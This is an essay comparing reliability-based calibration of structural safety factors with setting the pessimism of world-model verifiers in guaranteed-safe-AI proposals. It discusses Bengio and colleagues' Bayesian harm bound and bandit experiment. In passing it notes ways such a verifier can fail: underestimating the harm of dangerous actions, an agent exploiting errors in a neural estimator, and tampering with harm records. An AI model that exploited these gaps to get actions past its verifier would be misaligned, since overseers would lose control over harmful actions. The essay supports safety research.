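# Whether reliability-based calibration can set the pessimism of AI safety world models

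## How do structural codes turn a target failure probability into safety factors?

Committees that write structural design codes use reliability-based calibration to choose safety factors, so that structures designed with those factors come close to a target probability of failure. Some AI safety proposals would check an AI system against a world model, a mathematical description of what would follow from the system's actions, that deliberately overestimates danger. Someone has to decide how large the overestimate should be, and the question is whether they could use the same calibration procedure.

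To design a floor beam, an engineer divides the steel strength given in the code by one number, multiplies the loads by one or two others, and checks that the reduced strength still exceeds the increased load. These numbers are partial factors, which are safety factors that each apply to one load or one strength rather than to the whole design. The engineer rarely calculates the probability that the beam will collapse, because the committee that chose the factors handled the probability theory. *Calibration* (Köhler, 2020) arranges design methods in levels, with full risk analysis at the top, explicit reliability calculation below it, and the everyday check with factors at the bottom. The upper levels fit each case better but take too much labour and expertise for ordinary buildings, so committees use them to tune the simple check.

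### Load, resistance and the reliability index

The load is whatever acts on the structure (its own weight, people, snow, wind) and the resistance is what the structure can withstand. Nobody knows either exactly while the design is still on paper. Steel bars from one mill vary in strength, and no one can say how heavy the worst snowfall of the next fifty years will be. The calculation therefore treats both as random variables, a resistance R and a load S, and the structure fails when S exceeds R. The point where they are equal is the limit state. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, defines it more generally as the boundary between the desired and the undesired state of a structure, which leaves room for limits on sagging or cracking as well as on collapse. The failure probability is then

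P_f = P(R − S ≤ 0)

For any decent building this is a very small number, and engineers prefer to put it on another scale. The reliability index β is

β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A higher β is safer. A failure probability of one in a hundred corresponds to a β of 2.32, one in ten thousand to 3.72, and one in a million to 4.75, so each further step up the scale buys a larger cut in P_f than the one before.

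The index is easiest to understand when R and S are independent and normally distributed. Write μ for a mean and σ for a standard deviation. Then

β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

The numerator is the average margin between resistance and load, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that margin. β is therefore the number of standard deviations between the average outcome and failure. With other distributions, this interpretation is no longer exact, and β is just a conventional way to express P_f.

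A failure probability must also specify a period, since a building is more likely to meet a severe storm in fifty years than in one. For the collapse of ordinary buildings, the Eurocodes, the common European structural standards, set a target β of 3.8 over 50 years, which is a P_f of about 7 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 14,000. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), the British edition of the standard that governs the others, gives the matching one-year target as 4.7. The two targets agree if each year's worst load is independent of the last, since a yearly failure probability of about 1.3 in a million, repeated over fifty years, comes to roughly 6.5 × 10⁻⁵.

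The same BSI text describes these target failure probabilities as notional, meaning that they are working values for comparing designs and need not match real failure rates. The target is therefore not a forecast that one ordinary building in 14,000 will fall down in fifty years. Real failures depend heavily on human error, such as a misread drawing or a missing bolt, which the calculation leaves out.

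The second generation of the Eurocodes keeps the 2002 standard's value of 3.8 as the "central" reference value, though national authorities may choose their own, according to a presentation by the chair of the responsible committee (Formichi, 2025, *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’*). The new text again makes no allowance for gross human errors. The contents of BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026) include an annex on reliability analysis and code calibration. The older generation remains usable in the United Kingdom until BSI withdraws it on 30 March 2028.

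### The calibration procedure

Sørensen (2002), in *Optimal, reliability-based code calibration*, divides calibration into seven steps. The committee writing the code first defines the class of structures the safety factors will cover, specifying the materials, kinds of load and ways of failing. Because it cannot examine every future building, the committee picks representative designs and weights each by how common or important it is. It also chooses the code's format, including how many safety factors to use. More factors allow a closer fit to each type of structure but make the code harder to use.

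Each strength and each load then gets a probability distribution and a coefficient of variation V, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Sørensen gives typical values of 5% for the strength of steel, 15% for concrete in compression and 15 to 20% for timber in bending. Permanent loads such as self-weight have a V of 5 to 10%, and variable loads such as wind and snow have a V of 20 to 40%. Another variable, usually with a V of 3 to 15%, represents error in the engineering formulas.

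The committee next needs a target, β_t. It can take one from a standard, or calculate the β of structures designed to an older, trusted code and adopt that value. Sørensen stresses that a target should be used with the distributions assumed in deriving it. The same beam can have a β of 3.8 under one set of assumptions about snow and 3.5 under another, so a target is of little use to a committee that doesn't also adopt the matching models.

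With the target in hand, the factors follow from two values for each variable. The characteristic value X_k is the figure that engineers look up, by convention a rather low strength (one that 95% of specimens exceed) and an average or rather high load. The design value X_d is the more pessimistic figure that goes into the safety check. For a normal variable, Vrouwenvelder gives

X_d = μ(1 − αβ_tV)

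The partial factor is the ratio between the two values: X_k / X_d for a strength, X_d / X_k for a load.

The α in this formula is the sensitivity factor, and it does more work than its size on the page suggests. It measures how much of the uncertainty in the margin comes from the variable in question. For a resistance it is

α_R = σ_R / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

and for a load it is the same expression with σ_S on top and, in the Eurocode convention, a minus sign in front. The minus sign makes the design value of a load come out above its mean. The reason for having α at all is that a very weak beam and a very heavy load seldom arrive together, so it would be wasteful to push both of them the full 3.8 standard deviations in the bad direction. The sensitivity factors split the required distance between the two, and the more uncertain variable takes the larger share. The resulting pair of design values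 is the most likely combination of load and resistance at which the structure would fail.

Köhler points out that separate committees cannot use the formula to set exact factors for steel and snow independently, because α_R contains the standard deviation of the load. The correct factor for steel therefore depends on what the steel is holding up. Finding the exact α requires solving the whole reliability problem, and then the factor is no longer needed. The Eurocodes avoid this by using the same standard values in every case, 0.8 for the main resistance and −0.7 for the main load.

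Factors found in this way suit some structures better than others, so the last stage is an adjustment over the whole set. For a trial set of factors, the analyst designs every representative structure so that it only just passes the code's check, calculates the β that each design really has, and adds up the squared misses:

Σ w_j (β_j − β_t)²

Here w_j is the weight of design j. A computer adjusts the factors to minimise the sum. This formula penalises a structure that is safer than the target as much as one that is equally far below it. Sørensen mentions variants that penalise shortfalls more heavily or set a minimum β for every design. The committee then applies engineering judgement and tradition to the results before it publishes the factors.

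### A worked example

Take one resistance and one load, both normal, and a target β of 3.8.

For a resistance with V = 0.10 and α = 0.8, the design value is μ_R(1 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 0.10), or 0.696 μ_R. The characteristic value, which about 95% of specimens exceed, is μ_R(1 − 1.64 × 0.10), or 0.836 μ_R. Dividing the characteristic value by the design value gives a partial factor of about 1.20.

The load has a V of 0.20. With α = −0.7, its design value is μ_S(1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.20), or 1.532 μ_S. If the code uses the mean as the characteristic value of this load, the partial factor is about 1.53.

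A design that just passes has equal design values, so 0.696 μ_R = 1.532 μ_S, and the mean resistance must be 2.20 times the mean load. The factors have done their job at this point and it is possible to check them against the definition of β. Set the mean load to 1. The mean resistance is 2.20, its standard deviation is 0.220, and that of the load is 0.200. Then

β = (2.20 − 1) / √(0.220² + 0.200²) ≈ 4.04

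and P_f is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. The target was 3.8, or 7 × 10⁻⁵. The design is safer than anyone asked for.

The surplus comes from the standard sensitivity factors. The squares of the true factors always add up to 1. In this design, the true factors are 0.74 for the resistance and −0.67 for the load. The rounded standard values are both slightly larger in magnitude, and their squares add up to 1.13. Multiplying the target reliability index of 3.8 by the square root of 1.13 gives 4.04, the figure Köhler obtains. A mean resistance of 2.10 times the mean load would have met the target exactly. The rounding raises the required mean resistance by about 5% and cuts the failure probability by more than half.

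The rounding is meant to cover cases where one variable dominates, but it does so only up to a point. For two normal variables, the standard values achieve at least the target reliability when the standard deviation of the load is between about 0.4 and 1.8 times that of the resistance. The 2002 standard permits their use over a much wider range, from 0.16 to 7.6. At the upper end of that range, the same arithmetic gives a β of only about 3.0, a failure probability of roughly 1.2 × 10⁻³. The same factors can therefore be conservative for one design and fall short of the target for another, and a designer cannot tell which from the factors alone.

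### One set of factors for many structures

Köhler illustrates the effect of changing the structure with a simply supported beam that carries its own weight along its length and a single variable load at the middle. The coefficient of variation (V) is 10% for the strength, 15% for the permanent load and 40% for the variable load. The target reliability index is 4.2, with the variable load modelled by its yearly maximum. For a 6-metre span, a direct reliability calculation gives a required plastic modulus (a measure of the cross-section's bending capacity) of about 301,000 cubic millimetres.

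Many sets of partial factors lead to that same beam. One set is 1.05 on strength, 1.34 on the permanent load and 1.44 on the variable load. Another, which Köhler derives from the true sensitivity factors, is 1.18, 1.10 and 1.31. The two sets are equivalent for the 6-metre beam because the second set's higher factor on strength offsets its lower factors on the loads.

The factors from the sensitivity method miss the target at other spans. The bending effect of the beam's own weight grows with the square of the span, while that of the load in the middle grows only in proportion to the span, so in a longer beam more of the bending comes from the beam's own weight, which engineers can predict well. Köhler minimises the sum of squared misses over a range of spans and gets factors of 1.08 on strength, 1.38 on the permanent load and 1.35 on the variable load, which leaves a sum of 0.026. An older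 format, with a single global safety factor on the whole design, can reduce the sum only to 1.88 over the same beams, because changing that factor shifts all the βs up or down together and cannot even them out.

A larger exercise by Sørensen shows more clearly how the factors respond to the target. It covers 54 cases, combining three materials, two variable loads and nine mixtures of permanent and variable load. The factor on the permanent load stays at 1 when the variable load dominates.

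| Variable | V | Factor for β_t = 3.8 | Factor for β_t = 4.3 | Factor for β_t = 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental load | 0.40 | 1.39 | 1.60 | 1.83 |
| Imposed load | 0.20 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Steel strength | 0.05 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Concrete strength | 0.15 | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| Timber strength | 0.20 | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.45 |

Raising the target reliability index from 3.8 to 4.8 divides the notional failure probability by about ninety. The factor on steel barely changes, while the factor on the environmental load rises by about a third. The optimisation adds most of the caution where the uncertainty is, because a quantity that varies little needs only a small increase in its factor.

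The Eurocodes usually apply a factor of 1.35 to permanent loads and 1.5 to all variable loads, whether wind, snow or people. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) calculated β for 810 design equations using these factors. Under the most cautious of the three permitted rules for combining loads, the weighted average β was 3.74, close to the target, but individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. The least reliable design was therefore more than two thousand times as likely to fail as the most reliable, though both satisfied the same code. The paper then gave each type of load its own factor, choosing the values that minimised the squared deviations from the target β. These were about 1.2 for permanent loads, 1.60 for imposed loads, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow, and they reduced the standard deviation of β from 0.46 to 0.24.

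*Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) reports average indices that generally exceed the target, but the scatter is again large and some designs fall short. The typical Eurocode building is slightly above or slightly below 3.8, depending on whose distributions one uses. The large scatter appears in both studies and is probably a more reliable finding than the averages.

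Reliability-based calibration works on paper, but it has had limited influence on existing codes. Committees have not adopted the optimised factors, and Formichi quotes the reasons from the European Commission's background report on Eurocode reliability: the theoretical basis is open to question, the track record shows no urgent need for change, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. Much of the present code did not come from optimisation either. According to the 2002 BSI text, long experience of building was the main basis for most of its partial factors. Slobbe (2022), in *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, adds that researchers on the Eurocode committees for particular materials still do not generally practise reliability-based calibration, probably because they find it too complex.

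### What the procedure takes as given

Every number above depends on measured variability. If the load in the worked example really has a V of 0.30 instead of 0.20, and the design keeps its mean resistance of 2.20 times the mean load, β drops from 4.04 to 3.23 and the failure probability rises from 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ to about 6 × 10⁻⁴, more than twenty times as high. The calibration would not reveal the error, because it uses the wrong V throughout. The shape of the distributions also matters, because failures this rare come from the far tails. The committee behind the 2002 standard mostly used normal distributions for variable loads because they were simple, although extreme-value distributions would suit those loads better, according to the BSI text. Engineers can at least improve their estimates by testing more steel and collecting more years of snow records.

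The procedure also needs the class of structures to stay much the same over time. The weights and representative designs describe what people build now, so the factors suit future buildings to the extent that those buildings resemble the set. In Köhler's beam example, a different span moved β off the target even though the material and loads stayed the same. The class also consists mostly of single members. JCSS's *Reliability*, part of the model code of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, distinguishes the reliability of one component from that of a whole system and calls for further analysis of what follows when a component fails.

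The optimisation finds the factors that best match β_t, but it doesn't test whether β_t is a good target. Code writers choose β_t separately, raising or lowering it according to the consequences of failure. Historically, they have often based it on existing practice. For example, American committees settled on a β of about 3.0 after assessing traditionally designed members, according to the National Academies' *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation*.

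Calibration also requires that the loads not depend on the design. Köhler, in *Target Reliability II*, describes calibration as a game between the code writer and Chance. The code writer picks a target, Chance picks a structure, a designer sizes it to meet the target, and Chance then picks the structure's actual loads and strengths. Chance draws the loads from the same distribution however strong the designer makes the structure. Snow, for example, does not get heavier because a roof has a weak joint. Vrouwenvelder lists vandalism and terrorist attack among the foreseeable actions on a structure but sets them aside as extremely difficult to model, because the person behind such an action generally aims for a load higher than the resistance.

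## What makes a world model pessimistic, and what would calibrating it involve?

A beam passes its check when its reduced strength exceeds the increased load. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI would put an AI system, or each of its actions, through a comparable check before either can affect the outside world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave these proposals their name. Nobody can test an AI system on every input it might meet, and a proof could in principle limit the risk from untested inputs, which a clean test record can't do.

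The check combines the world model with a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which looks for a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For an AI system that proposes switching plans for an electrical grid, the world model would contain the physics of generators and lines, the specification would forbid overheated lines, and the verifier would try to prove that a proposed plan overheats none of them. The proof applies only to the model, so if the model underestimates a line's temperature, a plan can pass the check and still burn the line out. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition therefore requires the world model to over-approximate the relevant effects conservatively, if feasible, but doesn't specify by how much.

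### Two ways to be pessimistic

A world model can be pessimistic by predicting a range of behaviours instead of a single one. The verifier then has to show that every behaviour in the range is safe. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. This prediction can be true without specifying the exact temperature. Specialists in formal methods call a model sound if everything it implies is true, however much it leaves out.

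The same reply gives a biological example. An analyst could guarantee that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body, by comparing each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair would let the virus in. The reply acknowledges that, because this check treats any possible entry into a cell as dangerous, it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

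Here the width of the range sets how pessimistic the model is. Raising the model's temperature limit from 50 to 60 makes it more cautious, but neither limit comes with a probability. To choose between them based on a target, an engineer would need to know how often the real temperature exceeds each one, which is the same kind of information a structural code needs about snow.

Another way to be pessimistic is to keep many hypotheses about the world, each with its own probability, and to rely on whichever plausible one predicts the most harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem. The paper introduces it with a panel of people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If we average the members' forecasts of harm, the others could outweigh the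 correct member. But the highest forecast is never lower than the correct member's, so anyone who acts only when the highest forecast is low is safe. However, one member with an implausible theory might block every action, so the method needs a rule for deciding which theories are plausible enough to count.

### The Bayesian harm bound

In the paper, a theory assigns probabilities to everything the system might observe and also to harm, which either happens or does not. Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, theories that predicted them well gain probability at the expense of the rest, and the updated value is the posterior. The system ranks the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest and builds a credible set. The n-th theory, i_n, belongs to the set if

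P(i_n | data) ≥ α × Σ_{m≤n} P(i_m | data)

A theory is included if its posterior is at least a fraction α, between 0 and 1, of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. At α = 1 only the most plausible theory is included, and smaller values admit more.

Suppose that four theories remain once the data are in.

| Theory | Posterior | Forecast probability of harm | Enters the set when α is at or below |
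|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The average forecast, weighted by the posteriors, is a 4.5% chance of harm. With α at 0.1, the set contains theories 1 and 2, and the worst forecast is 1%. Lowering α to 0.05 adds theory 3 and raises the worst forecast to 30%, and lowering it to 0.01 raises the worst forecast to 90%. So the worst forecast changes in jumps as α changes, and it isn't pessimistic when α is large enough to put it below the average.

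Proposition 4.5 of the paper gives a value of α that is small enough. Write i* for the true theory, P(i*) for the prior it had before any data, and δ for the probability of failure that the user will accept in the bound itself. If

α < δP(i*)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest forecast of harm in the credible set is at least as high as the true probability of harm. This holds for all actions and all times together, so δ does not grow with the number of actions.

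The proof works because misleading data rarely lower the posterior of the true theory far. When the true theory generates the data, the expected value of 1/P(i* | data) never rises from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to a share price on which nobody can expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δP(i*). A cutoff below that level then keeps the true theory in the set throughout, so the set's highest forecast is always at least as high as the true theory's.

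The theorem does not require independent observations, which is useful because an agent's choices affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed distribution. This bound needs no α, because the true theory eventually becomes more probable than every rival, but it holds only after an unspecified number of observations.

The remaining assumptions are hard to meet. The system must consider the true theory and give it a prior above zero. It must also calculate the posteriors and the worst forecast exactly, whereas a realistic system would estimate them with a neural network, whose errors an agent might learn to exploit. The theories must also represent harm itself accurately, which is harder if someone can tamper with the records of it.

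A verifier that uses the bound rejects any action whose bound is higher than a threshold C. This threshold determines how much estimated harm the verifier allows, while the cutoff α determines how pessimistic the estimate is.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tried the verifier on a small artificial bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Each of the ten options had ten features, all either 0 or 1 and visible to the agent. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determined which features counted toward the reward. An option's average reward was the number of those features set to 1, and each actual reward varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

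An episode lasted at most 25 steps. If a reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, which the researchers counted as a death. They set the limit at the average reward expected from the best of the ten options, so in a typical episode the bandit had a roughly even chance of exploding each time the best option was chosen. This setup imitates situations where profit conflicts with safety.

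There were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, and each was a theory. The agent started with equal belief in all of them, updated its beliefs after every reward, and favoured options with a high expected payoff. At each step the verifier removed the options it rejected, and the episode ended if it rejected all ten. For comparison, the researchers ran one verifier that used the plain average over theories and another that "cheated" by using the true probability of harm. They averaged the results over 10,000 episodes for several values of C.

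With α close to 1, the verifier rejected few options and the agent died often. The agent also earned more, although at C = 0.1 early deaths eventually began to reduce the total reward. With α close to 0, the verifier rejected almost everything, even at the larger values of C, and both deaths and rewards were low. With α in between, the verifier performed much like the one that used the plain average, sometimes worse on both reward and deaths and sometimes better on both. The experiment gives no evidence that a well-chosen α beats simple averaging, although the theorem does not cover averaging.

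The threshold mattered too. Even the cheating verifier, which made no estimation errors, allowed many deaths at C = 0.1 because, as Bengio and colleagues explain in a footnote, a 10% risk at each of 25 steps compounds to a 93% risk over the episode. A threshold for single actions is hard to judge without knowing how many actions there will be.

The researchers also measured how often the bound overestimated the true probability of harm, using an agent that chose at random, with no rejections and no deaths. The theorem guarantees that the bound will be high enough with a frequency of at least 1 − α/P(i*). The prior P(i*) was 1/1,024, so for any α above about 0.001 this expression is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing. At the larger values of α, the bound still overestimated harm far more often than the theorem required.

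The overestimates came mostly from the less dangerous options. For options with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. A verifier can therefore have a high overall success rate and still underestimate the harm of the actions it is meant to stop.

These comparisons require knowing the right answer. The researchers generated the hidden list themselves, so they could calculate the true probability of harm for every option and compare it with the bound. They also knew that the true theory was among the agent's 1,024 and that its prior was exactly 1/1,024. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the experiments as toy settings in which the Bayesian calculations can be exact. Bengio lists as an open question how to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it.

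### Matching the parts

Most parts of the structural procedure have some counterpart in this scheme.

| Structural code | AI safety counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Effects of the AI system's actions | Loose: no measured distribution |
| Resistance | Whatever stops those effects from becoming harm | Missing from the bound |
| Limit state | Safety specification | Close |
| Partial factor | Cutoff α | Loose: α does not multiply anything |
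| Target reliability | Acceptable chance of harm, divided between δ and C | Close in form |
| Class of structures | Deployments that share one α and one C | Missing outside toy problems |

Engineers measure load and resistance separately, snow at weather stations and steel in laboratories. Each theory in the Bayesian bound instead gives the probability of harm directly, without a separate quantity for resistance. There is therefore no margin R − S for a pair of sensitivity factors to divide, even though the effects of an AI system's actions are a natural counterpart of load, and backups, human supervision or anything else that keeps an action from doing damage might be seen as resistance.

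The safety specification does the job of the limit state, although it is much harder to write down than a collapse criterion.

The cutoff α is most like a partial factor because it is the number a committee could publish and a verifier could apply. Raising the factor on snow from 1.5 to 1.6 means that every roof that carries snow must be slightly stronger. In the example with four theories, by contrast, lowering α from 0.10 to 0.09 changes nothing, but lowering it to 0.08 multiplies the bound by thirty.

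A weaker theorem in the same paper does use a multiplier. It multiplies each theory's forecast by that theory's posterior, takes the largest product and scales it up by 1/(δP(i*)), where P(i*) is the prior on the true theory. If δ is 1% and that prior is one in a thousand, the multiplier is 100,000, whereas the usual Eurocode factors on loads are 1.35 and 1.5. Bengio and colleagues note that the result can be far above 1, and then it no longer limits a probability.

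The class of structures corresponds to the set of deployments that would share the same settings. The bandit can be calibrated because its episodes come from a known distribution. A computer could adjust α and C until the death rate came as close as possible to a target, much as Sørensen's procedure adjusts partial factors. To do the same for AI systems in general use, a committee would need a catalogue of deployments with known probabilities of harm. Without one, it can still use the theorem alone to work out what settings a given target implies.

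### Working backwards from a target

Bengio and colleagues do not derive α and C from a target. The following calculation extends their work, using only their theorem and elementary probability.

Suppose an AI system takes N actions and the verifier approves each one. Harm can come about because the bound fails at some point, which has a probability of at most δ over the whole run. It can also come about while the bound holds, because an approved action may still carry a small risk. In that case the true risk of each action is at most C, so N actions together contribute at most NC. Hence

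P(any harm) ≤ δ + NC

Take a target of 10⁻⁵ over a million actions. On the structural scale this is a β of about 4.26, which lies between the Eurocode's 50-year and one-year targets for the collapse of ordinary buildings. If each term gets half of the allowance, then δ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ and NC = 5 × 10⁻⁶, so

C = 5 × 10⁻¹²

The verifier may then approve an action only if the chance of harm is five in a trillion or less under every theory in the credible set.

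The cutoff depends on the prior as well. If the true theory had a prior of 10⁻⁶, the theorem requires

α < 5 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻¹²

α and C match here only because the number of actions is a million and the prior is one in a million. The paper also gives an upper limit on the size of the credible set. If the most plausible theory holds half of the posterior, a cutoff this small could admit up to about 140 billion theories, any one of which could block an action. The set may be far smaller when the data are good, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

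Some of this severity is avoidable. Most actions would presumably have bounds well below C, so a verifier could keep a running total of the bounds and stop when it reached 5 × 10⁻⁶. A riskier action could then use the allowance that harmless ones left unused. Changing the split between δ and NC helps less, since giving the whole allowance to one side only doubles that side's share.

The prior is a more serious obstacle. The system assigns a prior to each theory, but nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody can tell which of those priors is P(i*). Engineers can measure the variability of steel by breaking more bars, but no such repeated test is available for P(i*).

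A prior of one in a million for the true theory may also be far too optimistic. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes the goal as a predictor that fits the data and has a small description length. A common way to favour short descriptions is to halve a theory's prior for every binary digit it takes to write down. Under that rule, a theory with a prior of one in a million is about 20 digits long, which is less than three characters of ordinary text. A theory of 1,000 digits, the length of a short text message, would have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and the same target would require an α below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰⁷. If the true theory is not among the candidates, its prior is zero and no positive α satisfies the condition.

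A committee could still agree on a figure for P(i*) and calculate a failure probability from it. That probability would be notional, like the Eurocode's, but its most influential input would not be based on measurements. Bengio and colleagues suggest a different approach in their open problems, using bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, so that no single theory has to be right about everything.

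### Telling safe actions from dangerous ones

Even a well-chosen α may achieve little. When Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues presented their paper on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that being conservative with a world model "doesn't seem to buy much". Greenblatt thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting a model that predicts the world well. The example was computer code that might contain a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. Being conservative with a model that cannot distinguish such code from safe code would mean never running any code.

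The objection applies to every pessimism setting. If safe and dangerous code receive the same bound, the verifier approves both or rejects both, whatever the values of α and C. Structural calibration rarely has this problem, because the engineering formulas already rank designs fairly well. They give a thicker beam a higher strength, for example, so the partial factor only has to set the cutoff in that ranking.

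Joar Skalse, one of the paper's authors, replied that a world model only has to predict the variables that matter to the safety specification, over the range of outputs the AI system may produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the Earth's climate. Similarly, proving that an AI system will never copy itself to an outside computer might not require a very detailed model. Greenblatt answered that almost anything can influence the safety variables, so predicting these variables may be as hard as predicting the world in general. Skalse accepted that ambitious specifications would need more detailed models.

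The disagreement is partly about which specifications people will want. The virus check supports Skalse, because it would separate many harmless sequences from dangerous ones without a model of the whole body. It would also reject a few useful therapies. Greenblatt's zero-day is a harder case, because the dangerous property is by definition one the software's maintainers have missed.

Greenblatt also asked how anyone could ever act while being conservative over a million models. Skalse answered that hypotheses can be partial. For example, a random building may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching any particular floor plan, but it almost certainly has a door. Partial hypotheses would help with tiny priors as well as overcaution, but Proposition 4.5 currently applies to complete theories.

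In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues also address the broader worry that the world is too complex to model. They propose that verification account for uncertainty about the world model, so that the guarantee already allows for the model being wrong. This makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but it does not help the model tell two pieces of code apart, because the extra uncertainty raises the bound on both. Similarly, when α was close to 0 in the bandit, the credible set was so large that almost every option looked dangerous under some theory, and the verifier rejected safe options along with the explosive ones.

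## Can pessimism be calibrated without failure statistics?

Bengio and colleagues could compare settings on their bandit because it could explode thousands of times without hurting anyone. There is no such record of catastrophic AI failures, so a committee could not measure how often a verifier with a given α lets a catastrophe through. It could get that data only after catastrophes had happened, too late for calibration to prevent them.

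*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) illustrates the same difficulty with a bridge. A designer simulates the bridge and accepts the design if no beam carries more than its strength divided by a safety factor, say 3. The designer cannot be sure that 3 is enough, because past observations help in choosing the simulated winds and loads but leave the probability of future extremes uncertain. Wind can also make the deck oscillate, and the traffic on it may react in unforeseen ways. A learning AI system, especially one that learns by interacting with people, would probably contain feedback loops that are even harder to simulate.

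Structural engineers set safety factors without counting collapsed buildings. If a building code can get its reliability target from something other than failure statistics, perhaps a world model can get its pessimism setting that way too.

### Calibration to existing practice

Load and resistance factor design, the American counterpart of the partial factor method, reached steel buildings in 1986, and setting its reliability targets did not require a count of collapsed buildings. Its β of about 3.0 came from traditionally designed members. According to the National Academies, this value refers to a steel member starting to yield under gravity loads at some point in 50 years. The corresponding probability is 0.0013, or roughly one in 40,000 a year. Other targets were set relative to this one, such as about 4.0 for connections, so that a beam would give way before its joints did.

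Engineers who wrote rules for offshore oil platforms used the same method with much less history to draw on. The American Petroleum Institute issued the first formal guidance in 1967, and work on a version with separate load and resistance factors began in 1979. The new factors kept platforms roughly as safe as those built to the old rules, with a β between 2.0 and 2.8 over 20 years.

Galambos explained in *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (1972) why the old rules could be trusted. The American Institute of Steel Construction's specification had produced satisfactory structures since 1921, and Galambos inferred from the lack of "serious and consistent complaints" that its probability of failure must be at least acceptable.

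A wartime steel shortage in Britain unintentionally tested public tolerance of lower safety factors. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, recounts that British engineers used a safety factor of 2.0 on reinforcing steel in the early 20th century. When steel ran short in 1939, the British Standards Institution cut the factor to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension. The lower values still seemed reasonable after the war, and the factor settled at 1.7 for both.

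Later American targets are more explicit, though not obviously better founded. The commentary to ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard on design loads, lists acceptable failure probabilities for hazards other than earthquakes, from 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year for benign failures to 7 × 10⁻⁷ a year for sudden ones that cause widespread damage. For earthquakes, it gives the chance of collapse once a specified severe earthquake has struck, which is 10% for ordinary buildings. *Building Performance Targets per ASCE 7-16, FEMA P-695, and NIST*, a help page from the structural software company ideCAD, describes the earthquake values as notional, meaning that they express what the committee intended and that neither experience nor in-depth analysis has validated them.

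Civil engineers publish targets without showing that real structures meet them, so an AI safety committee could ask why its own numbers need a stronger basis.

### Why calculated and observed rates differ

Reliability calculations cover random variation, such as a weak batch of steel or an exceptional snowfall. They leave out gross errors in planning, design, construction and use. *Design and Construction Error Effects on Structural Reliability* (1987) attributes most structural failures, and most of the damage costs, to these errors. Thoft-Christensen (2008), in *Papers*, concludes that calculated failure probabilities are much smaller than observed ones, and adds that the calculated probabilities describe an idealised model rather than the structure itself.

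Many studies attribute 60 to 90% of structural failures to human error, according to Ren (2024), in *Human and Organizational Factors Influencing Structural Safety*. If the true share is 80%, a code that halves the risk from random variation reduces total failures by only 10%. A larger safety margin also absorbs some mistakes, but no safety factor makes up for a column that the builders left out. The percentages are uncertain because people design and build every structure, so an investigator can trace almost any collapse to somebody's error. Ren criticises the building industry for stopping there instead of asking what led to the error.

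Hidden reserves, by contrast, make a structure safer than the usual check indicates. The check treats one member at a time, but in a redundant frame the neighbours of a failing member can take over its load. The National Academies put a well-designed redundant frame's chance of partial or total collapse at about one in a million a year, roughly a tenth of the figure for a single member.

Teichgräber studies a less visible reserve, the caution built into the simplified models of wind and traffic that the Eurocodes supply. Replacing such a model with a more accurate one may remove caution that the partial factors implicitly depended on, so Teichgräber proposes adjusting the factors at the same time. A pessimism setting could need a similar adjustment. If a committee chose α while using a crude world model that overestimated most harms, it might need a smaller α to stay equally safe with a more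 accurate model.

The table compares notional rates with estimates for real structures. Where a source gives β for a longer period, the yearly figure is the failure probability divided by the number of years.

| Structure | Kind of figure | Failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| Steel member, United States | Notional, β = 3.0 over 50 years | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Bridge girder, United States | Notional, β = 3.5 over 75 years | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
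| Offshore platform component | Notional, β = 2.0 to 2.8 over 20 years | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| Buildings in general | Estimated rate of collapse | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| Bridges, United States | Observed in one state over 25 years | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

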